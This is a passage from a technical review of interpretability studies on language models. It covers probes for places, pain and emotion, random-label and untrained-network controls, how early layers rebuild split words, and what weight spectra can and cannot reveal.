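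Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models. Their advantage could come from richer word associations or from something different in kind, and he says his comparisons can't fully separate the two. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, so larger models might order places better or generalize further. Averaging ignores word order, so his static scores are a lower bound on what word associations can provide.

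### Pain and emotion

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used similar methods to search for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 sentences, each ending in "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, such as a knife slicing into a finger. The other half are controls that share something with pain, such as footsteps coming closer, which suggest fear. The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, after removing the directions along which the controls vary most.

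They measured how well the direction separates the two groups by AUC, the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control. Guessing gives 0.5. Across the models, AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 on held-out sentences and between 0.85 and 0.94 on a second set of rigidly templated sentences.

With averaged static vectors, Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 on the first set and 0.77 to 0.80 on the second. The best keyword-based classifiers in an independent review reached 0.73 and 0.67, and the reviewers concluded that the separation was not lexical. The static-vector results show that this conclusion holds only for surface features, such as whether particular words appear.

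The cosine between the pain and fear directions depends on the baseline subtracted to compute them. Its low average of 0.12 was another argument for a specific pain direction, but that direction came from subtracting an average that included the fear sentences, which pushes the two apart. In a later version, Tagliabue and colleagues reported that the cosine rises to 0.58 when both directions use neutral sentences as their baseline. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors, where the cosine rises from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.61.

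The language models stay ahead on other tests. Tagliabue and colleagues responded to the static-embedding objection with tests of their own on GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They got similar AUCs, but the static vectors did not reproduce several other properties of the pain direction:

| Test | Language models | Static word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pain against intense positive experiences | Separated in all 25 models | AUC 0.66–0.71 |
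| Cosine between the directions from free and templated sentences | 0.61 | 0.14–0.30 |
| Average score of first-person pain sentences | 0.84 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Average score of third-person pain sentences | −0.07 | 0.29–1.15 |
| Harm aimed at the model, minus suffering of the user | 1.03 | −0.44 to 0.30 |

The last three rows are in standard deviations. The last one uses conversations in which a user aims harm at the model, such as insults or threats, and conversations in which the user describes their own suffering, such as an injury or a bereavement. In the language models, the first kind scores much higher on the pain direction.

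The test by Tagliabue and colleagues rules out averages of static vectors as an explanation for these properties. They conclude more broadly that statistical correlations between words cannot account for them, which the test does not show. Averages of static vectors discard word order and give "sharp" the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". A model with better statistics of word use in context might reproduce more of the results without representing pain in any stronger sense.

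Their more informative controls keep the wording of insults nearly fixed but have users aim them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The score on the pain direction fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult, and its rise above neutral conversations shrank by about half. The score therefore depends partly on who the insult is aimed at.

They also wrote second-person praise, compassion and validation. These sentences scored −0.03, between −0.35 for neutral conversations and 0.43 for harm aimed at the model. Addressing the model as "you" may therefore explain about two-fifths of the rise from neutral conversations to harm. The researchers read the activations at the point where the model was about to reply, and acknowledge that this test can't distinguish the model's own pain from that of whoever speaks next.

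The evidence for emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes partly from stories that never name the emotion. To get a direction for the concept instead of the word, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, and told it to avoid the emotion word and its direct synonyms. But a story about a man who is desperate because he has lost his job, his wife has left him and he is about to be arrested contains many words that often occur near "desperate".

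The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering twelve emotions, which another researcher had generated with a Qwen model under the same instructions. Averaged static vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. Classifying stories with these vectors gave the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for a uniform guess. Directions computed only from the static vectors of the emotion words gave the right emotion for 28 to 33%. He also tested Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, and removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

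Banning the emotion word is therefore not enough to rule out a lexical explanation. Because the stories were different, we can't tell from the experiment how much better Claude does than static vectors. Averaged vectors also couldn't provide some of the evidence about Claude. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Claude has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. An average of word vectors would hardly change, so a systematic change in the activations needs another explanation. Both research groups report that adding their directions changes what the models do, which no comparison with static vectors can address.

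### Random labels

A probe may also score well because of its own flexibility or the structure of the dataset. Researchers usually check for this by fitting the same probe to labels that have no real connection to the vectors. Hewitt and Liang proposed such control tasks in 2019.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used such a check on commercial models that turn whole texts into vectors. Their method needs only a few examples. To get a time axis, they add up the differences between the vectors of early and late texts, then rank other texts by cosine similarity with the sum. With three pairs of State of the Union addresses, one model's ranking of the speeches from 1988 to 2019 agreed with the true order at a Kendall's τ of 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

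For the control, Feuerstein and colleagues used newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025 and picked the example days at random. The axis ranked other days much better when the example days were labelled early or late by their true order than when the labels were assigned at random. This makes it unlikely that the time axis is just noise in a high-dimensional space. It does not rule out that the axis tracks vocabulary, because news from 2020 and 2025 uses different words, and correctly labelled examples would pick up that difference. Feuerstein and colleagues attribute the signal to gradual changes in content, and found that the axis did not reliably order dates outside the period covered by the examples. Names can also mislead the method, which put the Statue of Liberty far from New York, possibly because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

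Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about random labels in *LLMs Explain't*. They studied feature norms, which are lists of properties that people associate with concepts. Many studies predict these features from word vectors and take success as evidence that the vectors encode them. Abdelhalim and colleagues used the input embeddings of BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, and three published sets of norms. McRae's and Buchanan's norms record whether people list a feature for a concept, while Binder's contain ratings on 62 scales.

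They then repeated the prediction with shuffled features, which kept only the range of values and how rare the features were, and with random numbers. They also estimated a ceiling for each condition by using the same method to predict the features from themselves. The shares of the ceiling in this table follow from their scores:

| Norms | Real features | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Shuffled features | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Random numbers |
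|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 77% | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 82% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 55% | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 82% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 51% | 0.01 |

The first two rows measure how well the ten highest-scoring features match those people listed (F1). The Binder row is a rank correlation.

Abdelhalim and colleagues write that shuffled features reached "nearly the same scores" as real ones, but in the table the shuffled scores are only 33 to 41% of the real ones. The gap is smaller when each score is taken as a share of its own condition's ceiling. But "nearly the same" is an overstatement even for the McRae norms, where shuffled features reach 77% of their ceiling and real ones 93%, and it doesn't fit the other two.

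Two of their other controls are also weaker than they look. In one, they replaced the categories in the McRae norms, such as "animal" for "dog", with random ones. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, but a small drop is expected because all the other features stayed the same. In the other, they replaced Binder's ratings with differences in word length and still got high correlations. Embeddings may well contain information about word length, even though it has nothing to do with meaning, so this doesn't show that the method finds information where there is none.

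The study does show that a score on feature norms means little without a shuffled baseline and a ceiling. An F1 of 0.25 is close to the method's maximum of about 0.27, even though it looks low, and 0.10 of it may be due to the structure of the dataset. The remaining 0.15 is evidence that BERT's token embeddings contain some information about the features, which fits the correlations that Kozlowski and colleagues found between embedding tables and human ratings.

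### Untrained networks

If a method finds the same thing in a network with random weights, training can't explain the finding. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope each direction, or latent, stands for one feature. Since there are tens of thousands of latents, they have a language model describe the texts in which each one is active, then test whether the description predicts where it is active in other texts.

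Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. In the larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The scores were near chance only when the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred.

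This suggests an explanation. In an untrained network, the vector for "lake" is random but the same every time, so a latent can respond to it and be accurately described as "active on the word lake". Random layers preserve much of this structure, because multiplying a sum of a few directions by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions. In toy experiments, random layers also seemed to add such structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

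Some evidence suggests that sparse autoencoders do find something of interest. In the trained model, latents in later layers were active on a growing variety of tokens, while those in the random copies mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The scores did separate trained from random networks in a one-layer transformer studied by Bricken and colleagues, and the gap was larger in the smallest Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is different because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily rare in the way that most word meanings are.

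They say they aren't claiming that trained models contain nothing more than random ones do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the paper under an earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title, which is about the metrics, fits the evidence better.

An untrained network would also be a useful control for the decoding of places. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". If several such names are in the fitting data, a probe can learn that the vector for "Iowa" goes with a latitude of about 42 and apply this to other counties in Iowa. This works even if the vector is random, as long as it is the same each time. Static vectors benefit from the same shortcut, so comparing them with a language model does not show how much the shortcut contributes.

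### How to judge a decoding claim

When someone reports that a probe can decode a property from a model, the following checks help establish what the result means. They are roughly in order of effort.

1. **Shuffle the labels and refit the probe.** Compare the real and shuffled scores directly, and give the ceiling for each. Whatever survives the shuffling comes from the probe or the dataset.
2. **Calculate what a coarse label would score.** If the country alone gives an R² of 0.96, report the correlation within countries and the median error as well.
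3. **Run the same probe on static vectors for the same items.** For names, include vectors for the correctly identified entity. If these do as well as the model, the decoding is no evidence of anything beyond word associations. If the model does better, check whether it sorts items into groups more accurately or also orders them within groups.
4. **Run it on an untrained copy of the model.** This keeps the tokenizer and the architecture but removes everything the model learned, so it exposes shortcuts such as shared words in names.
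5. **Hold out whole groups.** Leaving out a country tests whether the probe can fill a gap, while leaving out a continent tests whether it can extrapolate. A failure to extrapolate is weak evidence against a representation, because the linear probe may be at fault.
6. **Separate the property from the words.** Keep the wording and change the property, as with insults aimed at a different target, or use items whose words point the wrong way, such as a man with a Roman name who died in 1990. If the probe follows the facts instead of the usual associations, averaged word vectors can't explain the result.
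7. **Intervene on the vectors.** This is necessary only if the claim is that the model uses the property.

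## What the layers add to the token embeddings

Probes locate places much more accurately from Llama-2's later layers than from its token embeddings, so the layers must add information that the embeddings lack. One fixed vector per token is not enough because some words are ambiguous and some names span several tokens.

### Ambiguous words and split names

The word "bank" has one row in the embedding table, and the model copies out that row for both "the river bank" and "the savings bank". Every occurrence of the word in training adjusts the same row, so it ends up as a compromise between the two senses. For static word embeddings, one can write the compromise down. If 80% of the occurrences of "bank" in a text are financial, then for any context word c

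P(c | bank) = 0.8 P(c | financial bank) + 0.2 P(c | river bank)

Suppose 80% of the uses of "bank" are financial and the rest refer to a river bank. If "water" makes up 0.1% of the words near the financial sense and 2% of those near the river sense, it makes up 0.48% of the words near "bank" overall, which is wrong for both senses.

Attention can bring in the missing context. At the position of "bank", a head could give most of its attention to "river" and add information about rivers to the residual stream. But the financial part of the row for "bank" would still be there, because the model adds the same row in every text. The feed-forward block can remove it because the block is nonlinear. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 1 when the token is "bank", and another is 1 when attention has found a river. A neuron that adds the two, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0 outputs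 1 only when both are present. It can then add "sloping ground" to the stream and cancel "money". Real models probably spread this work over many heads and neurons.

In a decoder-only model, the layers can use only earlier words to clarify a word's meaning. In "The bank was muddy", the vector at "bank" can't reflect "muddy" in any layer, so the model can combine the two words only from "muddy" onwards.

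Names have the opposite problem, with several rows for one meaning. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Kilimanjaro" into "Kil", "iman" and "jaro". None of these rows can hold much about a mountain in Tanzania, since "Kil" also begins "Kilkenny" and "Kilmarnock". The model can't assemble the name before the position of "jaro", which is the first with access to all three pieces.

### How early layers rebuild words

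Researchers call this assembly detokenization. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for it in Llama-2-7B and three other models. They split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", fed the pieces to the model, and checked which row of the input embedding table best matched the activation at the last piece. In layer 15 of Llama-2, the best match was the row for the whole word in more than 80% of cases. When they added typos, which also break words into unusual pieces, the best match was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

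Words without a token of their own have no embedding row to compare with. "Unhappiness", for example, might be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". For such words, Kaplan and colleagues copied the activation at the last token into a new prompt, in place of a word the model was asked to repeat. With activations from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2 wrote out the full word in 64% of cases.

The test failed for 23% of the words, whichever layer the vector was copied from. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's internal vocabulary may not include these words, but the test may also have failed because the copied vector was a poor input. Repeating a word requires identifying it but not understanding it, so a success doesn't show that the vector represents the word's meaning.

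Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that, at the last token of a multi-token word or name, information about the preceding tokens fades in the early layers, while for single-token words it remains. They used this to list sequences that the model may treat as units. These include "reticulum" and "hydroxyl", but also "all that apply" and fragments of program code, so the units need not be words. The model can't have lost the earlier tokens altogether, since Kaplan and colleagues got it to write them out from the vector at the last token. It may recover them from information about the whole word.

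In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) worked out which components assemble a word from its pieces. They split single-token words in two and measured the cosine similarity, near the end of Llama-2-7B, between the activation at the second piece and the activation for the intact word. Where they split the word matters a lot. After "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions are almost the same as after "advanced", but after "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

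Busigin and Pinter then paired words that share a piece. The model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or" (0.91), but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). Both words end in "or", so any difference at that piece must come from the first piece through attention. They copied the output of attention at "or" in the model's second layer, a single vector, from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Over 6,409 such pairs, the swap moved the result 53% of the way to the first word. A similar swap between ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", had about an eighth of the effect.

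For pairs that instead had the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the output of the feed-forward block in the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the later one.

Kaplan and colleagues described the feed-forward step as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter disagree because the match with the intact word improved smoothly as they scaled the feed-forward block's output from zero to its normal strength. This is weak evidence, since a looked-up vector would also take effect gradually if they added it gradually.

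Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild. Two-piece words were 80% rebuilt by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. The process took 1 to 5 layers in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, and 5 to 10 in models that add a learned position vector to the token embedding.

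Each of these words had its own token, because the method needs the intact word for comparison. The mechanism may differ for names like "Kilimanjaro", for which the repetition test is better evidence.

### Frozen embeddings made from pictures

The layers may add enough meaning that the input table doesn't need to hold any. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested this by training models whose input vectors were made only from pictures of the tokens. Bochkov drew each token in a standard font, resized the image to 32 × 32 pixels, and used principal component analysis to turn the 1,024 pixel values into a vector with 1,024 entries. Bochkov then scaled the vectors to length one and kept them fixed throughout training.

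The models had 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters and were trained on about 9 billion tokens. Bochkov also trained models of the same design with ordinary, trainable embedding tables. At 0.5 billion parameters, the two kinds of model had nearly identical loss curves.

Bochkov's main claim is that the frozen models reason better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning with four options per question, one frozen model scored 22.3% and its trainable counterpart scored 11.4%. Bochkov attributes the gap to "representational interference", the idea that a trainable table has to encode both a token's form and its meaning, and encodes both less well as a result.

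But guessing would give 25%, so neither score shows any reasoning. A score far below 25% suggests that a model often fails to give a valid answer. A model that guesses at random would score about 11% if it picked one of the four options on only 45% of the questions, and about 22% if it did so on 89%. The difference between the scores could therefore come entirely from the format of the answers.

The advantage is also less consistent than Bochkov claims. Two frozen models with the vocabulary of Mistral Nemo, an open model, scored below the trainable models in most of the subjects shown. They differ from those models in size and vocabulary, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing either.

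The loss curves are better evidence, because they show that a transformer of this size can learn to predict text about equally well without any learned meaning in its input table. This suggests that a model doesn't need such meaning in its table, a question that Grindrod and Grindrod's clusters in RoBERTa could not settle. Ordinary models may still use the meaning in their tables, and their answers did change when Kozlowski and colleagues edited rows. The first layers of a model with a frozen table may also supply what the table lacks, because a feed-forward block can respond to each token's fixed vector by adding a learned one.

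The pictures contain some useful information, since "walk" and "walked" look alike. In a stricter test, Bochkov replaced the pictures with random pixel noise. That model also learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly, so something about the pictures helps.

Bochkov describes freezing only the input table, and doesn't state whether the output matrix was trained separately or tied to it. If it was trained separately, the model still learned a vector for every token, and Lopardo and colleagues' results suggest that next-token prediction has its strongest influence on the output side. Bochkov's conclusion that semantics "is not a property of the embedding matrix" would then hold only for the input. If the matrices were tied, the last layers had to produce vectors that match a picture of the next token, which would be more surprising.

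### Who did what to whom

Some parts of meaning can't be stored in a token table. "The dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" use the same rows, so the table alone can't distinguish who bit whom. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, measured how much the other weights contribute to identifying such roles.

Researchers trained four small models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, then gave the models sentences such as "The dog took a long walk in the park" with questions such as "Who took a walk?" A linear readout had to mark the start and end of the answer, and an F1 score measured how well the marked words overlapped with the correct ones.

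The main experiment froze the layers but continued to train the token embeddings. The largest model scored 44.7, compared with 26.1 when its layers were random. Part of that difference could come from the embeddings adapting to the task. A stricter version also froze every token embedding except the separator's. The separator stood between question and sentence, a role in which the models had never seen it.

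| Parameters outside the embeddings | F1, pretrained | F1, random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 23.9 | 24.4 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 27.9 | 27.4 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 30.5 | 27.8 | 2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 31.6 | 28.0 | 3.6 |

The differences are statistically significant only for the two larger models. For the largest, the gap shrank from 18.6 points to 3.6, so most of it had depended on retraining the embeddings.

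Retraining the embeddings helped only with pretrained layers. With random layers, the largest model scored no higher with trainable embeddings (26.1) than with frozen ones (28.0). The gain from retraining therefore doesn't show that the embeddings held the roles. Retraining probably helped by putting the questions into a form the pretrained layers could process, so the 3.6 points may understate what those layers can do.

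Griffiths and Musolesi also fitted probes to the pretrained vectors without adapting anything. Probes on the token embeddings scored about 10 points lower than probes on the layers. The best layer scored 17 in the smallest model and 31 in the largest, which was still improving when training stopped. All four models are tiny by current standards, so these scores may not hold for large models.

### How the geometry changes with depth

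The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies within the set. A ring of months has an intrinsic dimension of one, because an angle is enough to locate each month, although plotting the ring takes two principal components. Mabrok (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer of six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*. It peaked at about 20 to 22 around the middle layers and fell to between 11 and 15 in the last layers. The vectors have 768 to 2,048 entries, so the peak is 1 to 3% of the available dimensions.

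Mabrok concludes that activations lie on a smooth manifold, although Robinson and colleagues rejected that hypothesis for token embeddings. Low dimension and low curvature are compatible with a smooth manifold, but averages of dimension and curvature could easily miss the isolated irregular points that Robinson and colleagues tested for.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used a different measure, the participation ratio:

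PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Two components with variances of 4 and 4 give 64/32, or 2, while variances of 8 and 0 give 1. Haim and McNamee ran sets of a thousand Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and compared the activations at the final full stop. A full stop has the same row in every passage, so all the variation between these vectors comes from the layers.

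The vectors tended to spread over fewer dimensions when Haim and McNamee shuffled the words. Word order evidently adds distinctions that the words alone don't provide. But the result depends on which vectors one compares. Within a single prompt, shuffling the words tends to increase the intrinsic dimension of the token vectors.

Another test compared vectors at a position where the passages had different tokens. In the early layers, the angle between two vectors was unrelated to how similar their next-token probabilities were. In roughly the last third of the layers, smaller angles went with more similar predictions. Straight-line distance was not consistently related to the similarity of predictions, because it also depends on the vectors' lengths.

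Haim and McNamee got a matching result by changing the vector at the final position of prompts such as "Four months from May is". In the late layers, turning the vector towards the average direction for another month, without changing its length, shifted the models' answers towards that month. Changing only the length had almost no effect in any layer.

The architecture explains this result at the end of the network. These models use RMSNorm, which removes a vector's length before the unembedding matrix computes the scores, so only the vector's direction can affect the prediction. It is more informative that the relationship between angles and predictions starts well before the last layer.

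Nearness therefore means different things at different depths. In a late layer, two words can have similar vectors because similar text is likely to follow them. This may also be why the match Kaplan and colleagues found between a split word and its own row weakened after layer 15. The middle layers are better than the last ones for comparing word meanings.

### Human-like structure in the middle layers

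The human-like structure that Kozlowski and colleagues found in embedding tables reappears in the middle layers. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) used the same survey, this time with 32 rating scales. It could include all 360 words because the layers provide a vector even for words that the tokenizer splits.

They put each word into four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the activations over all tokens and prompts. The activations came from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. As in the earlier study, they built the direction for each feature, such as soft–hard, from ten pairs of antonyms.

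The words' positions along these directions correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and just over 0.8, depending on the scale. Three principal components explained more than 70% of the variance in the word scores, compared with 40 to 55% in the embedding tables. The two studies used different models, words and scales, so the increase can't be attributed to the layers alone.

The feature directions also overlap. If all 32 were at right angles and equally long, three components would explain 9% of the variance among them, but they explained more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger. The first component matched evaluation (good or bad) in both the survey and the models. The models' second and third components matched the survey's less well individually, but all three together covered much the same space as the survey's three.

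Steering a word's activations along one scale's direction had side effects on other scales, much as editing the word's row in the embedding table did. These side effects again followed the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions. Both the side effects and the intended effect were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

The researchers built these features as directions from antonyms they chose, at layers where early tests had shown clear structure. The results therefore don't show that the models would divide meaning into the same scales, or that every layer has this structure. Kozlowski and Boutyline also didn't compare their results with static word vectors, which have long been known to reflect human associations. Averaging the static vectors of the words in each prompt, as Barenholtz did for places, would show how much of the match with human ratings depends on the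 layers.

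## What the statistical distribution of weights can show

Besides its token table, a language model has several attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer. The simplest way to study them is to summarize their weights statistically. A histogram shows how many weights have each value. A spectrum shows how strongly a matrix amplifies its inputs, but not which directions it amplifies.

### Singular value decomposition

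Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a non-negative strength s, called its singular value. The piece multiplies the amount of v in the input by s and outputs that much of u. It is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line. The pieces' input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are their output directions. The list of singular values is the full matrix's spectrum.

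For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns a vector into its dot products with those rows. It turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Here the input and output directions for each singular value are the same, but in most matrices they differ.

### Shuffling and rotation

Three other matrices share some of these statistics but do different things:

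| Rows of the matrix | Entries | Singular values | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3 and 1 | (1, −1) |
| (2, 2), (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3.16 and 0 | (0, 0) |
| (3, 0), (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 3 and 1 | (3, −1) |
| (1, 2), (2, 1) | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3 and 1 | (−1, 1) |

The second matrix is a shuffled version of the first, so it has the same histogram, but it gives the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the first gives different outputs. The third has the same spectrum as the first, with its singular vectors rotated by 45 degrees. The fourth has the same histogram and spectrum as the first, but it reverses (1, −1).

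Shuffling the entries within every matrix of Llama 3 would likewise leave the histograms unchanged but turn the output into gibberish. Rotating the singular vectors of one matrix would make it amplify different inputs by the same amounts. (Ashkboos and colleagues could rotate the whole residual stream without changing the output only because they changed all the neighbouring matrices to match.) Neither a histogram nor a spectrum can therefore show which meanings a matrix stores. Finding those meanings requires looking at the directions, for example by comparing singular vectors with token vectors.

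Comparing weights entry by entry has the opposite problem, because it detects differences that don't matter. The neurons of a feed-forward block can be in any order. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reordered them at random, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. The block's output changed by less than 0.00001, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the model's instruction-tuned version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Histograms and spectra don't change when neurons are reordered, so they suit more general questions, such as how far training has moved a matrix from its random start.

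### Random matrices as a baseline

To answer that question, one needs to know what the spectrum of a random matrix looks like. Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is at most m, and fill it with independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m. Let c = n/m. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the singular values of a large matrix of this kind lie between 1 − √c and 1 + √c, with density

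p(x) = √(4c − (x² − 1 − c)²) / (πcx)

For a square matrix, this simplifies to √(4 − x²)/π, a quarter circle from 0 to 2. A feed-forward matrix is often four times as long in one dimension as in the other. In that case, c is 1/4 and the range is 0.5 to 1.5, so a singular value of 0.2 would be as anomalous as one of 1.8.

Suppose training adds a single rank-one piece, θuvᵀ, to the random numbers. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) shows how large θ must be for the piece to become visible in a large square matrix. If θ is greater than 1, the piece produces a singular value of θ + 1/θ, and the squared cosine between the matrix's leading singular vector and the true direction is 1 − 1/θ². If θ is less than 1, the largest singular value stays at 2 and the cosine is 0.

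| Strength of the learned piece | Largest singular value | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 |

The piece with strength 0.8 is invisible in the spectrum, but it still affects the output. Given the input v, the matrix produces an output with a component of about 0.8 along u. In a matrix 4,096 wide, the random numbers would typically contribute only about 0.016 in that direction, so a later layer could easily detect the piece's contribution. A matrix can therefore have learned something even if its spectrum looks random.

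### Large and small singular values in trained models

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B with this baseline. In all three, many singular values of the query matrices were above the random range, while those of the attention-output matrices stayed close to it.

The singular vectors outside the random range also matched the data better. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, they had cosines above 0.5 with principal components of the activations entering the matrix. The best match among 768 random directions would typically have a cosine only slightly above 0.1. This is good evidence that training shaped these directions, but it doesn't show what they represent.

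To test which singular values matter, Staats and colleagues set a tenth of them to zero at a time, in all of Pythia's matrices of one type, and recorded how much the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity sharply. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle. The researchers attribute this to the matrices not being square, which means that all their singular values start well above zero and training can store information by shrinking some of them.

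Small singular values seemed to matter even more after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes/no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through small singular values. But the difference could also arise because fine-tuning can repair the damage from an earlier removal. They also warn that removing small singular values from an aligned model could undo its alignment, but they didn't test this.

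Staats and colleagues also showed that a matrix can be important to a network even if it is untrained. They trained a small image classifier while keeping its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained version. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. The fully trained version still reached 50%, but the version with frozen layers fell to chance. Its later layers apparently depended on details of the random ones.

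### Heavy tails and model quality

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that the shape of a spectrum indicates how well a network has learned, a theory they call heavy-tailed self-regularization. They work with the squares of the singular values, λ. In well-trained networks, they found, the density of large values roughly follows a power law:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

When α = 2, values near 2λ are a quarter as common as values near λ, and when α = 4 they are a sixteenth as common. A small α therefore means a heavy tail, with relatively many very large values. The Marchenko–Pastur law has no such tail, since its density is zero above a fixed limit.

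*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports power-law fits to nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 network designs. Between 70% and 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4, and models with smaller exponents tended to perform better on new data. If this holds generally, one can estimate a model's quality without test data. *Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation* (2023) uses the exponent to score the quality of individual layers.

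The cause of the heavy tails is uncertain. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) points out that they could come from correlations between the weights, from extreme individual weights produced by training noise, or from both. Shuffling the weights can help distinguish these causes, since it destroys correlations but keeps extreme weights. In some trained networks, the spectrum has a heavy tail although the individual weights do not, so correlations must be the cause.

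The link to quality also has limits. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these measures "lack a rigorous statistical justification" and that the earlier predictions for vision models held when researchers compared models within the same group. Mahoney co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment.

Wilson and colleagues derive a measure that uses only the final layer's weights. At its best setting, it depends only on the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the squared singular values. For singular values of 3 and 1, the squares are 9 and 1, their arithmetic mean is 5, their geometric mean is 3, and the ratio is 1.67. They report that the measure predicts quality in vision models, Pythia and Qwen3.5. In their theory, there is an optimal heaviness for the tail, so a heavier tail is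 not always better.

Their derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, but they note that large language models often don't. Models within a family such as Pythia also differ mainly in size, and larger ones are usually better, so any statistic that changes steadily with size would predict quality within the family. The measure also can't show what a model has learned. Three of the four small matrices in the table have the same singular values, so they would get the same score, although one reverses an input that another leaves unchanged.

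### Single weights that ruin a model

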